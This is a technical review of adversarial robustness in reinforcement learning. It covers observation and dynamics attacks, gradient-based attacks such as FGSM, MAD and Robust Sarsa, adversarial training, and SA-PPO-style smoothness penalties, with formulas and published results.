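# Local adversarial attacks and worst-case return in reinforcement learning

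## What an attack can change, and what counts as the worst case

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a neural network, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Such agents play video games, control robots and drive simulated cars. They often do worse when conditions differ from those in training, perhaps because a sensor is noisy, real physics differs from the simulator's, or someone tampers with the system. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of agents that keep performing well under such disturbances.

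Researchers have measured the worst case in two ways. In much of the practical work, they measure how far a small change to one observation can push the agent's next action. Older theory uses the lowest total reward the agent could earn under any disturbance in a stated set. Comparing the two requires a common vocabulary, starting with terms for the undisturbed task.

### The undisturbed task

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. For a driverless car crossing town, the state s is the car's position, its speed and the traffic around it, and the action a is some mix of steering, accelerating and braking. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′, which depends on the car's physics and other drivers' habits. After each step the car receives a reward, say −1 for every second on the road and −1,000 for a crash. "Markov" means that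 the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or a distribution over actions, from what it observes. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a crash 100 seconds ahead contributes about −366 to the return instead of −1,000. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) notes that 1 − γ can also be read as the probability at each step that the process stops and gives no further reward. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy.

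Let J(π, P) denote the expected return from a fixed starting point when policy π is followed under transition model P. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy that maximizes J(π, P₀), where P₀ is the nominal model, which has no disturbance.

### Where a disturbance can enter

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits each time step into four exchanges, and an attacker can interfere at any of them. The environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation of it, the environment receives the agent's action, and the agent receives a reward.

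An observation attack changes what the agent sees but not the true state. For example, it can make a car's sensors report the wrong position without moving the car. Such an attack can do harm only by changing the agent's choice of action, so a policy that ignores its observations is immune. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-state example. When the attacker misreports the states, the policy that is optimal without an attacker earns nothing. It does worse than a policy that acts at random in every state, which earns the same with or without the attacker.

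A dynamics disturbance changes what actions do. For example, a car brakes as intended but slides further than expected. The agent's observations are accurate, and ignoring them doesn't protect it. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a false observation at one step affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that step, whereas altered dynamics directly change the next state and, through it, everything after.

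Action disturbances sit awkwardly between these. The agent picks a steering angle and the wheels turn to a slightly different one. Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give them a category of their own, beside changed transition probabilities, external forces and false observations. The 2024 survey by Schott and colleagues files them under dynamics, and the algebra supports that choice. If the attacker replaces action a by a′ with probability ψ(a′ | s, a), the agent in effect faces a new transition model:

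P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ ψ(a′ | s, a) P(s′ | s, a′), summing over a′.

The reverse does not hold, because ice can produce outcomes that no available action (or mixture of actions) would produce, and tampering with actions cannot.

Rewards matter less here because a deployed policy no longer learns from them, so corrupting them is mainly a threat during training. Benchmarks now cover more kinds of change. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, also tests delays between sensing and acting, and changes in the look or layout of a scene.

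### Two objectives

Zhang and colleagues formalised the observation threat as the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). It adds to an ordinary MDP a perturbation set B(s), the false observations an attacker may show when the true state is s. An observation adversary is a function h that picks one of them for each state. The agent then acts on h(s) while the environment moves on from s. Writing π∘h for the policy fed with false observations, the objective is:

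max over π of [ min over h of J(π∘h, P₀) ], with h(s) in B(s) at every state s.

A robust MDP leaves the observations alone and makes the transition model uncertain. The designer knows only that the model lies in an uncertainty set U, and the objective becomes:

max over π of [ min over P of J(π, P) ], with P in U.

In both lines, the inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return, and the outer maximum selects the policy whose worst case is best. The adversary moves second, knowing the policy. It controls a different argument of J in each line, corrupting the policy's input in the first and picking the environment the policy acts in in the second. Both guarantees concern expected return, so a policy with a good worst-case return can still do terribly in an individual episode.

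Two examples with cars show how these threats differ. The first car relies on a GPS reading that may be wrong by up to two metres, and it must pass between two walls with one metre of clearance on each side. If it steers by the reading, it may hit a wall, even though the road, tyres and brakes all behave normally. (Zhang and colleagues illustrate their model with a similar car.) Here B(s) is the set of positions within two metres of the true one, and a sound policy takes a wider road. The second car has an exact position reading but meets more ice than expected. At 50 km/h it stops in about 14 metres if the friction coefficient is 0.7, and in about 100 metres if it is 0.1. Here U is the set of transition models for friction coefficients in this range, and a sound policy slows down. Neither policy would help the other car much, because a wider road does little for braking and a lower speed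 does not correct the GPS reading.

Experiments partly support these categories. Among the methods that Chen and colleagues trained by interacting with a simulator, one trained on randomly varied physics did best under changed dynamics, and one trained against an observation attacker did best under false observations. But the second method also did best under altered actions, which its designers had not targeted, and the rankings varied with the task and the exact disturbance. The categories therefore describe threats well but are less useful for predicting how a particular algorithm will perform.

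An observation adversary also differs from ordinary sensor noise because it chooses the errors that most hurt the particular policy it attacks. In a partially observable MDP, the standard model of imperfect sensing, errors occur with fixed probabilities that the agent can plan around.

In the basic robust MDP objective, the adversary picks one transition model before the episode and keeps it, while the policy can use the whole history so far. Memory can therefore improve the policy's worst-case return, because early transitions give information about the chosen model. Grand-Clément gives a small example in which a policy that adapts after one revealing transition beats every policy that depends only on the current state.

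The two problems also differ in which step is hard. For observation attacks, McMahan and colleagues show that the inner minimum, the best attack on a fixed policy, can be computed in a finite task in time polynomial in the size of the task. The outer maximum, finding the policy that does best under such attacks, is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. With uncertain dynamics, even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard for a general uncertainty set. Rectangular sets, in which the adversary may choose the worst case separately at each state, avoid this difficulty.

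Zhang and colleagues construct an SA-MDP in which no policy based only on the current observation, whether random or deterministic, is at least as good as all others from every starting state. Guarding one state lowers the return at another. The objectives above avoid this conflict by fixing where the episode starts.

### How large the set should be

Worst-case return is defined only once B(s) or U has been chosen, and the two communities choose differently. For observations, the usual choice is every point within a distance ε of the true observation, where ε is the attack budget. For instance, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) lets each pixel of a game screen change by at most ε, a limit meant to keep the change hard for a person to notice. The budget renews at every step, and the basic SA-MDP lets the attacker use all of it each time.

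Uncertainty sets more often come from statistics. A designer estimates transition probabilities from a limited record of past transitions and defines U as the set of all models within some margin of the estimate. The guarantee covers only models in U. If U contains the true model with probability 95%, the optimal robust policy achieves at least its computed worst-case return with probability 95% or more, a result Grand-Clément sets as an exercise.

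An uncertainty set can also be too large. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, ran robust value iteration, a standard algorithm for robust MDPs, on a small grid with one rewarding goal and several penalty cells. With a rather large uncertainty set, the resulting policy avoided the path to the goal altogether. The algorithm had solved the problem correctly, but the set allowed disturbances so severe that heading for the goal was no longer worthwhile in the worst case.

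### Two meanings of "local"

People describe attacks as local in two senses, and running them together causes a good deal of confusion.

The first sense concerns the limit on the attacker. Schott and colleagues (2026) call control over disturbances local when the adversary can choose a new one at every time step, and global when it must choose one for the whole episode. For example, an attacker who may shift each GPS reading by two metres has local control, while an unknown road friction value that stays fixed for the whole trip is a global disturbance. Benchmarks such as Gu, Shi and colleagues' *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) offer both, as well as disturbances that change at intermediate intervals.

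The second sense concerns the attacker's goal. A per-state attack, also called myopic, picks each perturbation using an objective computed at the current state alone. Often the attacker looks for the false observation that most changes the agent's distribution over actions, without considering reward. A planning adversary picks perturbations to minimise the return over the whole episode.

Suppose the car is nearing a motorway junction and the attacker can choose between two false readings within the budget. One makes the car brake hard, which reduces the current reward by 5 for lost time and has no later effect. The other makes it drift into the exit lane, which leaves the current reward unchanged but reduces later rewards by 60 because of the detour. An attacker who counts only the current step chooses the first reading, and one who wants the largest change in action very likely does too.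 A planning adversary chooses the second. All three obey the same limit at the same step, so an attacker whose changes are limited at each step may still choose them for their effect on later rewards.

The SA-MDP adversary works this way, since h(s) must lie in B(s) at each step and h minimises the return of the whole episode. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) implements such an adversary for driving tasks. The adversary is a reinforcement learning agent that may slightly shift the reported position of a nearby vehicle at every step, and it learns which shifts lower the victim's overall return. Attacks on the dynamics can work the same way. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, an opponent applies forces to the agent's body at each step, and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

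Some attacks fall between the two. They choose a perturbation at the current state but score it with a critic, a network that estimates the long-run return of an action. If the critic comes from ordinary training, it estimates return assuming no further attacks. Such an attacker would notice that the exit lane lowers long-run return but would miss a plan that needs several false readings in sequence.

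The history of the field helps explain the myopic objective. Robust MDPs grew out of operations research, where planners had to make decisions with transition probabilities estimated from limited data. The idea dates back to 1973, and the field became active in the mid-2000s, with papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005. This work studied return over the whole horizon from the start. Attacks on observations came from image classification, where a classifier labels one picture and there are no later steps to consider. Huang and colleagues applied a standard attack on classifiers to game-playing policies in 2017, and McMahan and colleagues describe that paper and its contemporaries as aiming for large damage at the current time. The SA-MDP formalized the long-run objective in 2020, but *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) recounts that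 it lacked a practical way to build an adversary that pursued this objective. A learned adversary that did so followed in 2021.

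## Gradient attacks on single observations, and training against them

Searching the perturbation set B(s) by trial and error is slow when an observation has thousands of components. In a gradient attack, the attacker instead computes how the network's output changes with its input, using the same software that computes how the output changes with the weights during training. The attacker then shifts the input in the direction that does the most harm by some chosen measure. The attacks below differ mainly in that measure, and the choice matters a great deal.

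### Changing one observation

Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had devised for image classifiers. Their agents saw the last four screens of an Atari game, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1, so one observation was a list of 28,224 numbers. At each step the attacker does the following:

1. Run the policy network on the true observation s and note its preferred action a*.
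2. Compute the loss L(s) = −log π(a* | s), which grows as the probability of a* falls.
3. Run the network backwards to find how L changes with each pixel.
4. Raise a pixel by ε if that would increase L, and lower it by ε otherwise.
5. Show the agent the altered screen ŝ. The agent acts on it, and the game continues from the true state.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to one formula:

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ L(s)).

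If L were a linear function of the pixels, FGSM would be the best possible attack within the budget. Suppose every pixel had a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and ε were 0.001. FGSM would move the loss by 0.28, because all 28,224 small changes push it the same way. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.0017, 168 times less. Real networks are not linear, but they are often close to linear over large regions, which Huang and colleagues give as the reason such a crude method works.

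A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for each action, meaning the expected return from taking that action now and acting well afterwards, and always picks the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change to the screen usually doesn't change the choice, so the gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack. Huang and colleagues therefore used a softmax function to turn the Q-values into probabilities when computing the attack, while the agent itself still picked the action with the highest Q-value.

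In tests on four games with agents trained by three algorithms, pixel changes of ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. Neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image differ by 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the altered screen as an 8-bit image erases the change. An attacker would therefore have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software, because tampering with an 8-bit camera feed could not produce so small a change.

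They also tried limiting the total change across all pixels instead of the change to each one. With the same ε, the attacker can then turn about 28 pixel values from black to white and leave the rest alone. Attacks under this limit did the most damage of those they compared. On one Pong screen, the best such attack added a fake ball below the real one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger variant of FGSM that takes several smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and moves the observation back into B(s) if the step took it outside.

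### Choosing what to damage

An attack that lowers the probability of the best action may do little harm. Suppose a car's Q-values are 100 for driving straight on, 98 for slowing down and −500 for crossing into oncoming traffic. An attacker who only wants to displace the best action may get the car to slow down, which reduces its expected return by 2.

The attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) tries to make the agent take the worst action. It minimises −log π(a_w | ŝ), where a_w is the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state and ŝ is the false observation. Raising the probability of a_w from 1% to 30% may not change what an agent does if it always takes its most probable action, so the attacker also checks which action each false observation would produce. It computes one gradient, tries several random step lengths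 along it, and keeps the false observation whose resulting action has the lowest Q-value in the true state.

Later accounts describe this procedure imprecisely. For example, *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, calls it an adaptation of PGD. The 2017 paper did test a version that followed the gradient for many steps, but it did worse than the one-gradient version on cart-pole and mountain car, two small control tasks. Random noise with the same check also beat Huang and colleagues' attack on these tasks. An observation is only four numbers in cart-pole and two in mountain car, so random sampling covers the perturbation set well. The random-noise result probably would not carry over to game screens.

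Robots usually have continuous actions, such as joint torques, so the attacker cannot list the actions and pick the worst. Some training algorithms, including deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), learn a critic for Q(s, a), and the attacker can follow its gradient. Pattanaik and colleagues followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), the value of the agent's action in the false state. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the attack should instead minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value of that action in the true state. If a car's sensors show a false cliff edge on an open road, the critic may predict a very low return for the false state, but the car responds by slowing down, which does little harm on the real road.

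Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used training algorithms, learns only V(s), the value of being in a state, and not a Q-function. Zhang and colleagues extended the critic attack to PPO by looking for the false observation with the lowest V(ŝ). They noted that this has the same flaw as in the cliff example. The flaw matters because they also used the attack for training.

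They also proposed an attack that needs no critic. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the false observation that most changes the agent's distribution over actions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. PPO's policy for a robot is typically a bell curve around a mean action μ(s) with a fixed covariance matrix Σ. In that case the attacker solves:

max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)).

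This is the squared distance between the two mean actions, with more weight on the joints where the policy normally varies less. The distance reaches its minimum of zero when ŝ = s, so the gradient there is also zero and FGSM would leave the observation unchanged. MAD adds random noise to each of its gradient steps to get away from that point. Its objective does not include reward. Zhang and colleagues justify the objective by proving a bound on how much return a policy can lose when its action distribution barely changes. However, a large change in action may not reduce return at all.

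### Robust Sarsa: learning a critic for the attack

A critic left over from training may be inaccurate, or may not exist. Robust Sarsa, also from Zhang and colleagues, first learns a new one. The attacker freezes the policy, runs it in the simulator and records each state, action, reward, next state and next action (the initials give Sarsa its name). A new network Q then learns to minimise the sum, over the recorded steps, of:

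[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]².

The first term makes the estimates consistent from one step to the next, so that Q(s, a) approaches the return from taking a and then following the frozen policy. The second penalises large changes in the estimate when the action changes slightly. The recordings contain only actions that the policy chose, so they provide little evidence about others. Without the penalty, the critic's estimates can have spurious dips that send the attacker in a useless direction. A convex relaxation gives a guaranteed upper bound on the inner maximum, and training minimises that bound.

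Once the critic is trained, the attacker uses it to minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)) as before. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this attack reduced an ordinary PPO agent's return to 779, compared with 2,757 for the same attack without the penalty. The penalty also strengthened the attack on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, but on Humanoid the attack without it reduced the return more.

Zhang and colleagues compared their attacks on ordinary PPO agents, and also tried a weighted mix of Robust Sarsa and MAD. These are average scores over 50 episodes, with the same ε for every attack on a given robot:

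| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Lowest V(ŝ) | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Robust Sarsa + MAD | 733 | 927 | 884 |

On Walker2d, MAD lowered the agent's score hardly more than random noise did, while Robust Sarsa cut it by four-fifths. Tested only with MAD, that agent would have seemed robust. A score under attack is therefore only an upper bound on worst-case return, since a stronger attack may lower it further. Even Robust Sarsa can miss a stronger attack, because its critic estimates return as if no further attack follows.

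### What each attack costs

The compute requirements below follow from the published algorithms. A forward pass computes a network's output, and a backward pass computes a gradient. K is the number of gradient steps, and n is the number of step lengths tried. The requirements do not include the agent's forward pass on the false observation.

| Attack | Network passes per attacked observation | Extra simulator steps |
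|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 forward, 1 backward | None |
| Worst action, one gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward, then n forward | None |
| Critic attack | K forward and K backward, through policy and critic | None, if training left a usable critic |
| MAD | K + 1 forward, K backward, through the policy | None |
| Robust Sarsa | K forward and K backward, through policy and new critic | T × N, for T rounds of N steps to fit the critic |

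Pattanaik and colleagues report using 200 samples in their training runs. The passes for these samples are independent, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel, whereas gradient steps must run in sequence.

How much the passes slow training depends on how long the other steps take. Zhang and colleagues used a ten-step gradient search inside their training method, which penalises a policy for changing its action. They found that training did not take ten times as long, because simulating the robot took most of the time. The slowdown would be greater with a large vision network and a fast simulator. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists heavy computation among the drawbacks of traditional adversarial training.

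Robust Sarsa is better suited to evaluating a policy than to training one. It takes its extra simulator steps only once when testing a finished policy, but during training the policy keeps changing, so Robust Sarsa's critic would need constant refitting.

### Why these attacks became the default

The table shows much of these attacks' appeal. Deep learning software already computes gradients, and apart from Robust Sarsa the attacks need no additional experience. They also don't require training a second agent, which would have its own rewards, settings and ways of failing. Huang and colleagues said that exploratory research commonly uses an attack that needs little computation, even if it succeeds somewhat less often. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), an early survey of attacks on deep learning, similarly reports that researchers chose fast one-step methods for the first attacks on reinforcement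 learning because training already took so much computation.

Habit and available code also helped. Image classification already had tested attacks, and a policy that picks among several actions is much like a classifier that picks among several labels. For attacks on observations, the 2024 survey by Schott and colleagues lists about twenty gradient methods that aim to change the policy's output, many of which share their names with well-known attacks on classifiers. It lists only six methods that train an attacker to reduce reward.

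It is harder to establish whether *most* adversarial training still uses such attacks, because a list of methods doesn't show how often each is used. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) calls adversarial training one of the most widely studied kinds of defence, but this includes training against a learned opponent. The claim looks right for training against attacks on observations in the first few years after 2017. For current work, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that per-state gradient attacks remain standard tools. For instance, *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built on FGSM and multi-step gradient attacks. It uses 20 simulated control tasks to test agents that plan with a learned internal model of their surroundings. Attacks on the agents' value estimates or internal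 states often did as much harm as attacks on their choice of action, which is a further reason to doubt that change in action is the right thing to measure.

### Training against the attacks

The simplest form of adversarial training runs the attack during learning. On some or all training steps, the attacker replaces s with ŝ, and the usual algorithm updates the network from the resulting experience. This is meant to teach the agent to do well despite the attack.

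Early results were mixed. Kos and Song's *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) retrained a Pong agent on random noise and on FGSM perturbations, and the agent became more resilient. Behzadan and Munir (2017) periodically added perturbed states to the store of past experience from which a DQN learns, choosing perturbations that maximised the error in the network's value estimates. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, this training raised the score under attack from −21 to −5.

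Pattanaik and colleagues took agents that had already learned a task and trained them further under attacks that falsified their observations. They then tested the agents with changed physics, such as a heavier cart or a longer pole. On four tasks, these agents did better over a wide range of settings than ordinary agents with the same number of training steps. The attacks may have helped by forcing the agents into bad actions, which gave them practice at recovering. Pattanaik and colleagues did not test the agents against observation attacks.

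In 2020 Zhang and colleagues ran the missing test on PPO, with the attack active on either half or all of the training steps. On Hopper, the ordinary agent scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest one. The agents trained under attack scored 174 (half the steps) and 6 (all of them) even with no attack. On Walker2d they scored −11 and −113, against 4,620 for the ordinary agent, and on Humanoid they scored 234 and 141, against 5,271. With scores this low, the robots had evidently never learned to walk, so their resistance to attacks hardly matters.

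The Pong agent, a DQN trained with attacks on half its frames, did learn to play, but it scored only 10.1 without an attack, compared with a perfect 21 for an ordinary DQN. The training gave no protection against a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 1/255, under which both agents lost every point and scored −21.

These results are evidence against only one method of adversarial training, which used a weak attack. The PPO agents trained against the attack that minimises V(ŝ), which on Walker2d lowers an ordinary agent's score by less than random noise does. Training against it could hardly have prepared an agent for Robust Sarsa. But the attack's weakness does not explain why the agents failed even when they were not under attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute that failure to unstable training, which a stronger attack might well make worse.

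Their DDPG experiments partly separate the two problems, because DDPG does learn a Q-function, so the training could use Pattanaik and colleagues' attack. Each figure is for the median agent of 11 training runs. On Hopper, the score under the strongest attack was 606 for ordinary DDPG, 41 after training with half the steps under attack, and 24 after training with every step under attack. Training with half the steps under attack made the agent less robust on three of the five tasks and slightly more robust on two. So training against a better-founded attack still gave poor results, although the collapse was less complete. None of these experiments trained against an attacker strong enough to find a policy's real weaknesses. That became practical when researchers began to train the attacker as well.

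### Changes outside the ε-ball

The ε-ball, the set of points within ε of the true observation, poorly approximates the set of changes that a person would not notice. A game screen shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, but a pixel at the edge of a bright object may go from white to black, which is close to the largest change possible by the per-pixel measure.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents against small shifts and rotations, blur, altered brightness and contrast, changes of perspective, and compression artefacts. None of these changes requires knowledge of the agent's network. Korkmaz measured impact on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means a fall to the game's minimum score. In BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997 and a shift of one pixel in each direction had an impact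 of 0.985, compared with 0.982 for a strong gradient attack. In JamesBond, a one-pixel shift had an impact of 0.865, nearly twice the gradient attack's 0.451.

Korkmaz then tested two kinds of agent trained to resist changes within the ε-ball. One was Zhang and colleagues' DQN with a penalty for changing its action. The other, RADIAL, uses computed bounds on the network's output. These agents were less robust than ordinary ones to the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes over wide ranges of strength. Adding a constant of between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made the robustly trained agent collapse but barely affected the ordinary one. On the usual 0–255 scale, Zhang and colleagues had trained for changes of up to 1.

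Korkmaz's other comparison, which used fixed settings on BankHeist and Pong, is less one-sided. Most of the settings ruined every agent. The exception was blur, which on BankHeist had an impact of 0.983 on the ordinary agent and only 0.003 on the agent with the penalty. Training for the ε-ball thus made agents more fragile to some natural changes and much less fragile to at least one. Korkmaz suggests that gradient attacks mostly add fine-grained detail to an image, so an agent trained against them may become more sensitive to broad changes such as brightness. Whether or not that explanation is right, a good result inside the ε-ball is not evidence of robustness outside it.

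### Where to spend the budget

Most gradient attacks perturb every component of every observation. An attacker can do better by being selective, for example by choosing when to attack. In 2017 Kos and Song injected perturbations only when the agent's value estimate was above a threshold, reasoning that disruption does the most harm when the agent is doing well. The *ARB4WM* benchmark compares attacks on every frame, on half of the episode and on occasional frames. In its experiments, early or frequent perturbations were especially harmful.

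An attacker can also choose which parts of the observation to change. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (a different team from the 2020 one) illustrate this in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with a wheeled robot that must avoid hazards. The robot still reached its goal when they spread a fixed budget evenly over all its sensor readings, but not when they concentrated the same budget on the readings from the front.

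The STAR attack learns how to divide its perturbation budget among the components of the state. A second network, called a mask, takes the current state as input and sets each component's share. The mask learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the victim's reward as its own reward, which requires simulator steps. The direction of each change still comes from the sign of a local gradient, as in FGSM. STAR therefore accounts for later steps in dividing the budget, but not in choosing the direction of each change.

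On two simulated four-legged robots, whose state is a list of 34 numbers such as joint angles and velocities, STAR reduced the average reward by 33.9% and 37.4%. The best competing attack reduced it by 28.4% and 31.5%, and plain FGSM by 13.0% and 17.0%. The second figure in each pair comes from the raw rewards; the paper's own percentages for that robot are larger because they were calculated using the first robot's unattacked reward as the denominator. Apart from random noise, the competitors were all standard gradient attacks from image classification. One of them maximises KL divergence, much as MAD does, but the comparison included neither Robust Sarsa nor an attacker trained to choose the whole perturbation, so it is unclear how STAR would rank against those.

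## Penalising a policy for changing its action under small perturbations

Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative to adversarial training in the same 2020 paper where it left PPO's robots unable to walk. The agent trains on true observations, with a penalty added to its loss that grows when some false observation within the budget would change its action. They built versions for PPO, DDPG and DQN, and named them SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN after the state-adversarial MDP.

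### The penalty in SA-PPO

SA-PPO collects episodes just as PPO does. For each state s in them, it then does the following:

1. Look for the false observation ŝ in B(s) that most changes the distribution over actions, as measured by the KL divergence.
2. Multiply that divergence by a weight κ and add it to the PPO loss.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.

PPO's distribution over actions is a bell curve, so the divergence has a closed form. Let the action have k components, with mean μ and covariance Σ at the true observation, and μ̂ and Σ̂ at the false one:

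KL = ½ [ log(|Σ̂| / |Σ|) + tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ) + (μ̂ − μ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (μ̂ − μ) − k ].

The covariance does not depend on the state, so Σ̂ = Σ. The logarithm is then zero, and the trace equals k and cancels the last term. The penalty for one state is therefore:

max over ŝ in B(s) of ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

For a single steering command with a standard deviation of 0.1, a false reading that shifts the mean by 0.05 gives a penalty of ½ × (0.05/0.1)² = 0.125, and doubling the shift quadruples the penalty. Apart from the factor of ½, SA-PPO minimises the same quantity that the MAD attack maximises. Reward enters only through the ordinary PPO loss, and κ sets the balance between that loss and the penalty. Zhang and colleagues tried six values of κ between 0.003 and 1 and raised ε gradually from zero over the first three-quarters of training.

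*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) still uses this penalty, along with attacked inputs and a second smoothness term. It treats the action distribution at the true observation as a fixed target, so the penalty's gradient changes only the policy's response to the perturbed observation.

### Searching for the worst observation, or bounding it

The maximum over ŝ is hard to compute because a neural network's output can rise and fall many times within B(s). Zhang and colleagues tried two approaches.

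One method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the noisy gradient search that MAD also uses to move away from ŝ = s. SGLD finds one bad observation but may miss a worse one, so the value it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. Training can reduce this lower bound while the true maximum stays high.

The other is convex relaxation, which gives an upper bound. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, where x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must be between 2(0.9) − 3(0.6) = 0 and 2(1.1) − 3(0.4) = 1, and the next layer takes that range as its input. The ranges are valid but often too wide. If two units both output x₁ and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but the interval calculation gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2.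 Tighter methods track how each unit depends on the original input and enclose each unit's nonlinear activation function between straight lines. The region between the lines is convex, hence the technique's name.

When training minimises such an upper bound, the true penalty cannot exceed it. The bound is also a differentiable function of the weights, so training can make the network both smoother and easier to bound. Zhang and colleagues mixed interval bounds with a tighter method that takes a few times as much computation as a forward pass. Their Atari agents took about 15 hours to train without a penalty, 40 with a gradient search and 50 with relaxation.

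Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found a bug in the original SGLD code that most later codebases inherited. It made the noisy steps far too small early in training, when ε is still close to zero, so the search hardly left its starting point. Even after correcting it, they found a "huge gap" between SGLD's estimate and the relaxation's bound. The true maximum lies between the two. Some of the gap must come from SGLD, because another search method, power iteration, got closer to the maximum in one step than SGLD did in ten. Power iteration measures the gradient a tiny distance from s in a random direction, then jumps to the edge of B(s) in the direction the gradient indicates.

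SR²L, a related penalty proposed independently in 2020, can use a trained attacker to choose the perturbation. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) trains a second network to generate the false observation that changes the action most.

### The versions for DDPG and DQN

DDPG always takes the same action in a given state, so its action distributions at s and ŝ count as completely different whenever the two actions differ at all. SA-DDPG avoids this by treating each action as if it had Gaussian noise added, which makes the difference between the distributions roughly proportional to the distance between the actions. The penalty is then a constant times the largest distance ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖ over ŝ in B(s).

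With DQN, a false observation either changes the chosen action or does not. Let a* be the best action at the true observation. The penalty for state s is:

max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }.

If some false observation puts another action 2 points ahead of a*, the penalty is 2. The penalty falls until a* leads every other action by at least the small margin c throughout B(s), and then stays constant.

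### From a local change to a loss of value

Zhang and colleagues justify these penalties with a theorem about return. It measures the change in a policy by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. For the strongest observation adversary, the theorem states:

largest loss of value at any state ≤ α × largest distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all s and all ŝ in B(s),

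with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R, where R is the largest absolute reward. SA-PPO penalises the KL divergence because it is easier to compute, and the distance is at most √(KL/2).

At γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900 and α is about 19,800R. But every value lies between −100R and 100R, so no attack can lower the value by more than 200R. The theorem's bound is therefore uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.01 at every state.

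α is so large because a single changed action can affect the rest of the episode. If the distance is at most d, a false observation changes the action with probability at most d at each step. The attacked episode is identical to the normal one until the first changed action, after which the agent can lose at most 200R. Discounting makes an episode worth about 100 steps, so the total loss is at most 100 × d × 200R, or 20,000 dR.

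Some tasks come close to this limit. Suppose a car earns 1 for each step on the road, but one swerve puts it in a ditch, where it earns −1 on that step and every later one. Without an attack the car never swerves, and its value is 100. If the worst false reading makes it swerve with probability 0.01, its value falls to about −0.5. For much smaller probabilities, the loss approaches 20,000 times the probability, slightly above the theorem's bound. The published proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term, and restoring it gives α = 2R/(1 − γ)². This changes α by only 1% at γ = 0.99 and doesn't affect the conclusions here.

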